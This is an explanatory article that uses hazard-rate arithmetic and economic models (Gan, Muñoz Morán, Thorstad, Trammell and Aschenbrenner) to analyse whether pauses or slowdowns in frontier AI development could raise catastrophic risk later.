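# How Pauses in AI Development and Other Safety Measures Can Raise Risk Later

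## How can a measure that lowers risk now raise it later?

A pause in AI development is a fixed or open-ended halt to work that makes the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, more capable. People who want a pause mostly want to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Some critics object that a pause would also delay new medicines and economic growth. Others argue that a pause could lower the danger while it lasts but leave a larger danger afterwards, so that the chance of catastrophe over the whole period goes up. The same worry applies to other safety measures and long predates AI.

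Wildfire suppression is a well-studied example. Fire services in many countries try to put out every fire as early as they can. Each fire they stop leaves behind wood and undergrowth that would have burned, and this fuel makes later fires more intense and harder to put out. Fire ecologists call this the fire suppression paradox.

The size of this effect is hard to measure because people suppress at least some fires in almost every landscape, which leaves little to compare against. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, therefore simulated 1,000 fires, each with its own weather, in a generic western North American forest. They ran each fire under five policies: no suppression, three strengths of ordinary suppression, and a "progressive" policy that fights intense fires harder than mild ones. They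 repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, then did the same for 25 levels of fuel, simulating 5 million fires in each set. Under the strongest ordinary suppression, mean fire severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3. Drying from climate change would take 102 years to raise severity by the same amount under a high-emissions scenario.

That number measures an immediate effect, which Kreider and colleagues call the suppression bias. Crews can put out mild fires but not the fiercest ones, so the fires that remain are mostly fierce. The number doesn't measure the paradox, because no fire in the model changes the fuel available to later fires. The delayed effect appears in the runs in which they raised the fuel load each year. They took the yearly increase from earlier modelling of how much more dead wood forests in the western United States hold with suppression than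 without it. At that rate, about a century of build-up adds 0.22 points of severity, which is roughly as large as the immediate effect. Both figures are model outputs, though the model roughly matches American records on one point. The largest 1 percent of fires account for 91 percent of the burned area in the heavily suppressed runs and 98 percent in the records.

Suppression still reduced the total area burned in the simulation. The results support the claim that suppression makes the remaining fires worse, but they don't show that fire services would do less harm by not fighting fires at all. Kreider and colleagues recommend tolerating more mild fires and burning more land deliberately, not ending firefighting. Likewise, an argument against an AI pause may show that the pause raises some later risk without showing that it raises total risk.

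John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examine the general problem in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) through case studies from health and environmental policy. In their terms, the "target risk" is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is any danger the measure creates or enlarges. Chlorine in drinking water kills the microbes that cause typhoid but also forms by-products that may cause cancer. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new danger is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If an AI pause led to a worse AI catastrophe, the new danger would be of the same type and fall on the same people, but later. They advise weighing both dangers before acting and looking for measures that lower the two together.

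### Adding up risk over time

Comparing an earlier danger with a later one requires a common measure, usually the hazard rate. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that none has happened before. Its integral over a period is the cumulative hazard, H.

H is not itself a probability. A month's hazard only matters in those histories that have reached that month without a catastrophe, and the share of such histories shrinks as time passes. Call this share S. In each short interval dt it loses the fraction h·dt, so by the end of the period S = e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

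P = 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. That is slightly less than the 12 percent you would get by adding the monthly rates. The gap widens as H grows. At H = 1, adding the rates would give 100 percent, but P is only 63 percent.

P depends only on the total hazard, so the order of the months does not matter. If a measure lowers the hazard in March and the hazard in October rises by the same amount, the probability for the year stays the same. Safety measures whose first effects look the same can therefore have three different outcomes. In the table, which uses rates invented for illustration, a measure halves the hazard rate for the first six months of a year.

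| Outcome | Monthly rate, months 1–6 | Monthly rate, months 7–12 | H | Probability over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1% | 1% | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Risk removed | 0.5% | 1% | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| Risk postponed, unchanged | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Risk postponed and enlarged | 0.5% | 2% | 0.15 | 13.9% |

Someone who judged the measure at the end of month six would find the hazard rate halved in all three cases and call it a success each time. The cases differ only in the second half of the year, which that person would still have to forecast.

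A rebound is a rise in later risk that a measure causes after lowering earlier risk. Both cases with postponed risk include a rebound, but only the larger one raises total risk above what it would have been without the measure. In this example, the measure breaks even if the later rate is 1.5 percent a month. If the rate rebounded from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, the measure would still have lowered total risk. So a critic of a pause would have to show both that it would cause a rebound and that the rebound would exceed the earlier reduction in risk.

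No AI catastrophe of the relevant kind has happened, so these hazard rates can't be estimated by counting events, and any number given for them is a judgement. The formula combines such judgements correctly, but it can't make them more accurate.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Whether a pause removes a hazard or only postpones it depends partly on where the hazard comes from. A state hazard accumulates with time spent at a given level of technology. In a house with faulty wiring, for example, every month adds to the chance of a fire, so it is best to fix the wiring soon. A step hazard, which some authors call transition risk, accumulates with each advance to a new level of technology. Overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road is similar. The danger comes from the manoeuvre, so time spent behind the lorry does not add to it, and waiting for a straight stretch of road reduces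 it.

The distinction appears to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry treats asteroid impacts as a typical state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. It adds that a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to delay, because the better choice depends on the particular step. According to the discussion guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the danger of waiting in a world without advanced AI was low compared with the danger of the step to AI.

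If Bostrom is right about the proportions, waiting adds little risk. But a pause only postpones the step. Unless somebody makes the step safer in the meantime, the step hazard comes back in full when work resumes. In the terms of the table, that would be risk postponed unchanged. Bostrom's comparison also doesn't cover a pause today. He was comparing AI with a world that did not yet have it, whereas a pause now would hold the world at a level where companies already run very capable systems, and that level may well have a state hazard of its own.

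### The calls for a pause

The first prominent call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

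Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work. AI industry staff then issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures in one version and which The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* dates to 28 July. The signatories don't ask for a slowdown now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than possible.

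In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wrote that the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for a law that would limit the speed of development.

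Others think Amodei's plan falls well short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued a day later for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator when he ought to stop the car.

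### What "pause" can mean

These proposals would stop different activities, and what a measure leaves running matters at least as much for later risk as what it stops. At least five things go by the name of a pause or get discussed alongside one:

- A halt to frontier training, as in the 2023 letter. Developers stop building stronger models, but the letter expressly allowed other AI development to go on, including work to make existing systems safer and more reliable. Nothing in it stops the manufacture of chips.
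- A slowdown, or pacing, in which work continues below the speed that would be possible. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's own recommendation for that waiting period is 60 to 90 days.
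- A hold on release. Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were out of service for several weeks in 2026 because of US export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Strictly speaking, a hold of this kind is no pause in development, since a company that may not release a model can often go on training the next one.
- A pause triggered by test results. Amodei has suggested checkpoints, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes: once a model reaches a defined level of capability, its developer must produce evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further or deploying it. Such a pause has no fixed length. It lasts until the evidence is good enough.
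- A cap on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The 2023 letter quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. A cap still lets capability rise through better algorithms. Amodei prefers thresholds of capability to caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

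Nobody has observed an industry-wide pause on frontier AI, so the argument that a pause would raise risk later rests on reasoning about mechanisms and on models with assumed numbers.

One argument is that a longer pause means longer exposure to the dangers of AI systems already in use and to other threats that better AI might help reduce. Chips could also accumulate during a pause and allow faster progress once the restriction ends, a problem known as compute overhang. Researchers might learn too little during the pause to make later systems safer. Rivals who refuse to stop, or only pretend to, could catch up with the developers who stop. A pause could also end too early, never end, or use up the political will for a second pause when the danger is greater.

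## What do simple models of risk mitigation leave out?

Philosophers use a simple model to calculate the value of lowering the risk of human extinction, and in that model no safety measure can backfire. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, credits it to the philosopher Toby Ord. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

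Call the expected value of the future V. Humanity survives the current century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospect again, which is worth V. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four times as much as one century of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

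Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Those who survive gain v + V, which works out at v/r. The measure is therefore worth

f·r × v/r = f·v.

The result does not depend on the risk r. When risk is high, cutting it by a given fraction raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it saves is shorter because the same high risk returns every century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

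Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that extinction risk is very high this century and that lowering it has astronomical value. In the simple model, a measure that works only this century can't be worth more than v, however long the future might be and however high the risk is. Removing one percentage point of risk, as opposed to a fixed fraction of it, is worth less when r is high.

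He then loosens the assumptions to see whether this restores the astronomical value. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time and the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth half as much as the present century. If value stays constant but the measure cuts the risk of every future century by 10 percent, it is worth five-ninths of a century. He thinks the best way to defend the astronomical value is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk will stay high for several centuries and then fall to a very low level if humanity survives. He doesn't find that hypothesis well supported. He concludes that lowering extinction risk may still be valuable but perhaps not astronomically so, and that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

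You can accept or reject Thorstad's conclusion about how much effort extinction risk deserves without taking any view on pauses. His assumption that an action will have "no effect on future risks" is what matters for pauses. When he relaxes it, he considers only actions that also lower later risks. Because f·v is positive whenever f is, the simple model counts every measure that lowers today's risk as a gain. Using it to evaluate a pause would therefore show some benefit even if the pause raised the risk in later years.

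### How long a reduction lasts

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, relaxes most of the model's assumptions. It is the technical version of *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It uses years instead of centuries and lets risk and value vary in any way from year to year. It also adds a variable for persistence, Muñoz Morán's term for the number of years a reduction in risk lasts.

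A bill that restricts AI compute, a measure similar to an AI pause, might have a persistence of five years if people expect its repeal after the next election. A shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids could work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán hypothesizes that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, because political and technological change tends to weaken a measure's effect, and over a long enough time somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway.

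The value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. With constant risk and constant value, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth nearly ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending a reduction from 500 years to 2,000 adds less than half to its value, because humanity may well not survive to benefit from the later years. In a worked example, extinction risk is 0.2229 percent a year for the next century, about one in five in total, and 0.01 percent a year after that. A measure that halves the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of a world like today's.

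After those five years, the risk in the example returns to what it would have been without the measure. The framework could represent a worse outcome, since Muñoz Morán notes that a measure may replace the old path of risk with any new one. He also notes that f can be negative, for instance if an action makes nuclear war more likely by adding to political instability, but the report sets negative values aside. It does include scenarios with a second dangerous era far in the future, which lower the value of a five-year risk reduction by about a fifth, but that era arrives regardless of what anyone does now. A short-lived AI law can therefore appear in these results as a small gain but not as a loss.

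A small rebound in risk is enough to change that. In the worked example, if ending the measure raised the annual risk to 0.334 percent for the next five years, 1.5 times what it was before, almost all of the 28.6-year gain would disappear.

### A rebound in two periods

Whether a safety measure does more harm than good can depend on how much it raises risk later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in each of two periods. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. A pause halves the risk in the first period to 5 percent. In the simple model, the risk in the second period stays at 10 percent, so the chance of survival rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent. If the second-period risk instead rises to 14 percent, the chance of survival is 81.7 percent, and the pause still helps a little. If it rises to 18 percent, the chance of survival is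 77.9 percent, which is lower than without the pause.

Let g be the fraction by which the risk in the second period rises. The pause breaks even on survival when

(1 − (1 − f)r)(1 − (1 + g)r) = (1 − r)².

Solving for g gives

g = f(1 − r)/(1 − (1 − f)r).

With r = 0.1 and f = 0.5, g is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474, so the break-even risk in the second period is 14.7 percent.

So a rise of 4.7 points in the second period cancels a cut of 5 points in the first. The pause lets more histories reach the second period, so each point of risk there does slightly more damage. The effect is negligible when risks are small. At r = 1 percent, g is 0.4975, almost the same as f. At r = 50 percent, raising the second period's risk by one third cancels a halving of the first period's. The asymmetry disappears when risk is measured as cumulative hazard. In the 5-point example, the pause takes 0.054 off the first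 period's hazard and the break-even rebound adds 0.054 to the second's.

The simple model, though, measures value in periods of human existence, so it counts the time people live before a catastrophe as well as whether they survive. The table shows that model's results with the rebound added, assuming that the risk returns to 10 percent in the third period and stays there.

| Risk in periods 1 and 2 | Chance of surviving both | Change in the value of the future |
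|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% (no pause) | 81.0% | 0 |
| 5% and 10% (simple model) | 85.5% | +0.50 |
| 5% and 14% | 81.7% | +0.12 |
| 5% and 14.7% | 81.0% | +0.05 |
| 5% and 18% | 77.9% | −0.26 |

At a second-period risk of 14.7 percent, the pause does not change the chance of surviving both periods, but it still adds a twentieth of a period in expected value because catastrophe is less likely in the first period. Measured by value, the pause breaks even at a second-period risk of 15.3 percent. The two thresholds are closer together if a long, safe future follows the dangerous periods, because almost all the value then depends on surviving them.

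### What a fuller model has to contain

The 14 and 18 percent in this example are assumed. To judge which is closer to the truth for a real pause, a model has to derive the later risk from what happens during the pause, including what researchers learn, how much compute accumulates and what rivals do. Muñoz Morán's framework accepts any path of risk as an input but doesn't derive one from a policy. The risk also has to depend on how capable AI is and how fast it is advancing. A model with a single risk per period can't distinguish a year spent waiting at today's level of AI from a year spent racing to the next level. Because a pause exchanges one for the other, the model has to separate state hazard, the risk of staying at a level, from step hazard, the risk of moving to the next.

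Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of this kind in a series of working papers from October and November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents the base version, which has all of these parts except an active rival. Three companion papers adapt the model to other questions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds competing companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind.

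### How Gan's model works

The model covers a takeoff period from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. The developer divides it between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At "full speed", meaning the usual division and no regulation, 45 percent goes to serving customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

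Compute then drives capability:

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when AI systems of level F help with it. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. Gan lets φ rise tenfold over the takeoff period, since better AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Compute grows eightfold over 18 months, which multiplies the speed by another 2.8, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second.

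Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard of every later system. At the usual 5 percent share, S grows by 0.086 a month, which is called the safety yield. Each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard from later systems, and a year removes about 64 percent.

More compute for safety speeds up learning, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. A developer that put all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would learn 2.7 times as fast. During a pause in which all compute serves customers, learning continues at half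 its usual speed.

Capability and knowledge together set the hazard rate:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the state hazard of having systems of level F in use for a month. The term k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed gives a monthly rate. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. The cumulative hazard over the takeoff period determines the probability of catastrophe.

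Suppose a developer at full speed halts capability research for a year, keeps safety research at its usual share and gives the freed compute to customers. Gan sets state and step hazard equal at every date on the full-speed path, so stopping removes the step hazard and immediately halves the total monthly hazard. Over the year, safety knowledge lowers the total to about 18 percent of its pre-pause level. The developer then restarts with four times the compute. At its old research share, it advances twice as fast as before, so the monthly step hazard is double what it would be at the old pace. The total rises to about 53 percent of its pre-pause level.

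That jump doesn't show how the pause affects total risk. The developer now passes through each level of capability in less time, and it has an extra year of knowledge when it reaches the far more dangerous systems that come later. But it has also been exposed to an extra year of state hazard. Depending on the inputs, the equations can show the pause raising or lowering total risk, whereas in the simple model the pause was beneficial whatever the inputs.

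### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to Gan's model are mostly judgements, and the most important ones come from a single blog post, *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published this set of proposals for US regulation in August 2026, after what its staff described as most of a week of brainstorming. The staff say they are "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would go and how hard AI is to control. The post's figures, offered "for the sake of example", are the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors in an illustration of how one of the proposals would work.

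| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project judgement |
| Probability with regulation based on risk assessments | about 40% | AI Futures Project judgement |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Gain in research productivity over the takeoff period | tenfold | Gan's assumption |
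| State hazard's share of the total | half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the danger in the second half of the capability range | three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Safety yield | 0.086 a month | Gan's calculation from the 40% |

Gan acknowledges that the numbers are what the example's judgements imply, not estimates. The doubling time for compute has the firmest basis. Gan cites Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But that trend describes training runs, not all the compute a developer owns, and it comes from years when nobody restricted frontier research.

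The 75 percent is high compared with other estimates. As Gan notes, the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 75 percent applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations at 25 percent. The choice affects how steeply the hazard rises as well as its total. With 75 percent overall and three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the range, the monthly hazard climbs from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end. A hazard of 1.2 that lasted a whole month would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in that month.

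For pauses, the safety yield is probably the most important input, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from the judgement that regulation could lower the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent, which is a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. The pause itself adds only 0.018 of hazard because the first systems are not very dangerous. For the total to be 0.511, the knowledge gained during the pause must reduce the hazard that follows from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires a safety yield of 0.086 a month.

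The usefulness of an early pause is therefore an input to the model. Gan's papers can show what follows if a year of safety research is worth that much, and how growing compute or a rival would change the result, but they can't provide evidence that it is worth that much. The conversion from regulation to pause also gives learning too much credit. Gan's calculation attributes the entire fall in risk to the knowledge that comes with extra time, although the regulation that the AI Futures Project has in mind would also reward companies for choosing safer, more expensive designs and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

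When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, all but one of the paper's main comparisons keep their direction. This suggests that most of them don't depend on the exact length of the takeoff, but it doesn't test the equations themselves. The papers are recent work by one economist, so others have had little time to check them. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and says that he checked all the output himself.

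In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which excludes other disasters such as an engineered pandemic. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, a pause that only moved risk past that period would look better in the baseline than it was. The baseline also assumes that the developer follows whatever rule the regulator sets and that a pause ends on the planned date.

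## Does waiting itself add danger?

State hazard builds up during a pause. Some of it comes from AI systems already in use, and some from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe and very capable AI might help prevent.

Economists who study dangerous technologies have mostly assumed that a society that stops developing new technology is perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop that assumption and argue that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

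### Time spent at a dangerous level

An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), starts with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Write δ(A) for the hazard per year at that level and v(A) for the speed of progress there. The world spends 1/v years on each unit of technology, so the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

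Faster progress brings dangerous technologies sooner, but the world also spends less time in the dangerous range. Doubling the speed through some range of technology halves the hazard from that range, however dangerous it is.

If progress stops for good, the hazard rate stays constant and the cumulative hazard H grows without limit. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving is 90 percent over a century, 37 percent over a thousand years, and below 1 percent over five thousand years. Reversing progress would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world reset to 1924 might be safer at first, but it would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

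If the hazard never falls far enough for H to stay finite, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and a temporary speedup can't make it more likely. If the hazard does fall far enough, faster progress lowers H by bringing the safe period forward.

### What wealth and policy add

Nothing in that model explains why the hazard should ever fall, which is the same gap that Thorstad found in the "time of perils" hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fill it with an argument about wealth. They imagine a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the fraction of possible consumption that the planner keeps, the hazard rate is

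δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard, and sacrifice lowers it. In a poor society the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so at some point the planner starts paying for safety. The hazard then falls even though the technology keeps getting more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

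The fall is only fast enough for long-term survival if extra consumption quickly loses value to people as they consume more. Economists measure how quickly this happens with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In the model, long-term survival is possible if γ is above 1, but catastrophe is eventually certain if it is 1 or below. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 and cite several studies that support a value above 1.

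Their simulation sets today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and lets technology grow by 2 percent a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, and in the long run it falls by about 0.4 percent of its value each year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but it would also make the hazard 22 percent higher just after the jump.

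In this model, holding all technology at today's level for ten years adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, which lowers the chance of survival from 65 percent to about 64.4 percent. Permanent stagnation is fatal, so the argument against stopping forever is much stronger than the argument against a pause.

Unlike an AI pause, the slowdown in the model also affects every technology equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up some technologies and slowing others, for example by promoting vaccines and discouraging pathogen engineering, may lower risk more than changing the overall pace.

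The result also depends on safety policy responding to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is years from now. If technology stays at A = 1, H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. In this example, stopping technological growth is the safest choice. Many supporters of a pause see AI in roughly this way, because laws, treaties and safety research take time however fast the technology moves.

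*Existential Risk and Growth* also assumes a single planner who can adjust policy at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling. A country that fears a rival may take large risks even if it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves conclude that faster progress typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed is dangerous in itself. People who want an AI pause usually believe that at least one of these conditions holds for AI.

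### When speed itself is dangerous

So far the hazard has depended on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) add step hazard by making the hazard rate proportional to v^ζ, where v is again the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per year but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total hazard stays the same. In that case, a pause only postpones the remaining hazard, while stopping permanently would avoid it.

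If ζ is greater than 1, doing several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another, so going slower reduces step hazard. ζ might be greater than 1 if a developer has to release its next model before anyone has understood the last one.

With both kinds of hazard present, there is a best speed. Take ζ = 2, and let h be the state hazard per year and k a constant for step hazard. Each unit of progress then carries a hazard of

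h/v + k × v,

which is lowest at v = √(h/k). With invented values of h = 1 and k = 4, the hazard per unit is 5 at a speed of 1, 4 at a speed of 0.5 and 10.4 at a speed of 0.1. Halving the speed helps in this case, but cutting it to a tenth does much more harm than good.

The best speed is never zero as long as h is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point in the December 2025 version, in a passage that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026). But the best speed can still be far below the current speed, so the point doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. If the state hazard in the example were a hundred times smaller, the best speed would be 0.05 instead of 0.5.

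Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster progress may lower total risk even when ζ is above 1, because a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to adopt policies that protect it.

### Slower progress when safety research achieves nothing

Gan does the same accounting for an AI takeoff. Suppose that the developer never pauses and that safety research produces no knowledge. The cumulative hazard over the takeoff period is then

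H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here t′(F) is the number of months the developer spends on each unit of capability, and h(F) and k(F) are the state and step hazards from Gan's model. A slower path increases t′ at every level of capability, which raises the state term. The step term doesn't depend on time, so it doesn't change. Without learning, slowing down can therefore only add risk.

In Gan's scenario, the two terms are 0.693 each at full speed, and together they give the 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Halving the speed at every level would double the state term, raising the total to 2.079 and the probability to 87.5 percent.

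Gan calculates the effect of two rules proposed by the AI Futures Project, again assuming that safety research achieves nothing. He rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. One rule fixes how compute is divided, which in Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent for capability research instead of 50 percent. This stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points. The increase is modest because compute keeps growing, so most of the delay comes early. The developer spends about 2.5 times as long as usual on each gain in capability at the start, but only about 1.3 times as long by the end, where most of the danger is.

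The other rule requires developers to do their capability research with older AI models. The AI Futures Project's example uses models from nine months earlier, but Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that both rules delay AI by about a year. The rule then raises the probability by 16.8 percentage points. Most of the delay comes near the end, when the frontier is moving fastest and the old models are furthest behind it. That timing alone makes a year of delay raise the probability about three times as much as it does under the first rule.

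A pause can also lower risk, because the developer can make up some of the lost time afterwards. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything. The wait adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But compute keeps growing during the wait, so the developer later gets through the more dangerous levels faster, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises risk. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the benefit could shrink or disappear.

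The assumption that safety research achieves nothing is extreme. Gan also tests ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works. Across these versions, fixed compute shares lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the effect of the older-models rule ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. These numbers depend on assumed inputs, but the accounting identity doesn't. Anyone who favours a slowdown has to expect some benefit beyond the extra time, such as better safety research or safer steps.

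### Dangers that AI might reduce

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the gain from an extra year of safety research with the danger of another year without advanced AI. It treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a step risk, which humanity faces once, during a transition. If humanity survives that transition, an AI that shares human goals could remove most other threats.

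How much risk a delay adds depends on how large those other threats are. If they amount to 0.1 percent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's total hazard, they add up to about one percentage point over ten years.

To repay that, the delay has to lower AI risk, but by slightly less than one point. Call the AI risk without a delay p. A catastrophe from another source only makes a difference in the histories that AI would have spared, which are a fraction 1 − p of the total. If b is the background hazard per year and T is the length of the delay, the AI risk has to fall by

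(1 − p)(e^(bT) − 1).

A ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers AI risk from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent, or from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. If AI risk is below 1 percent, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

| Background risk per year | Cost of a ten-year delay | Fall needed if AI risk is 10% | Fall needed if AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03 points | 0.03 points | 0.015 points |
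| 0.1% | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |

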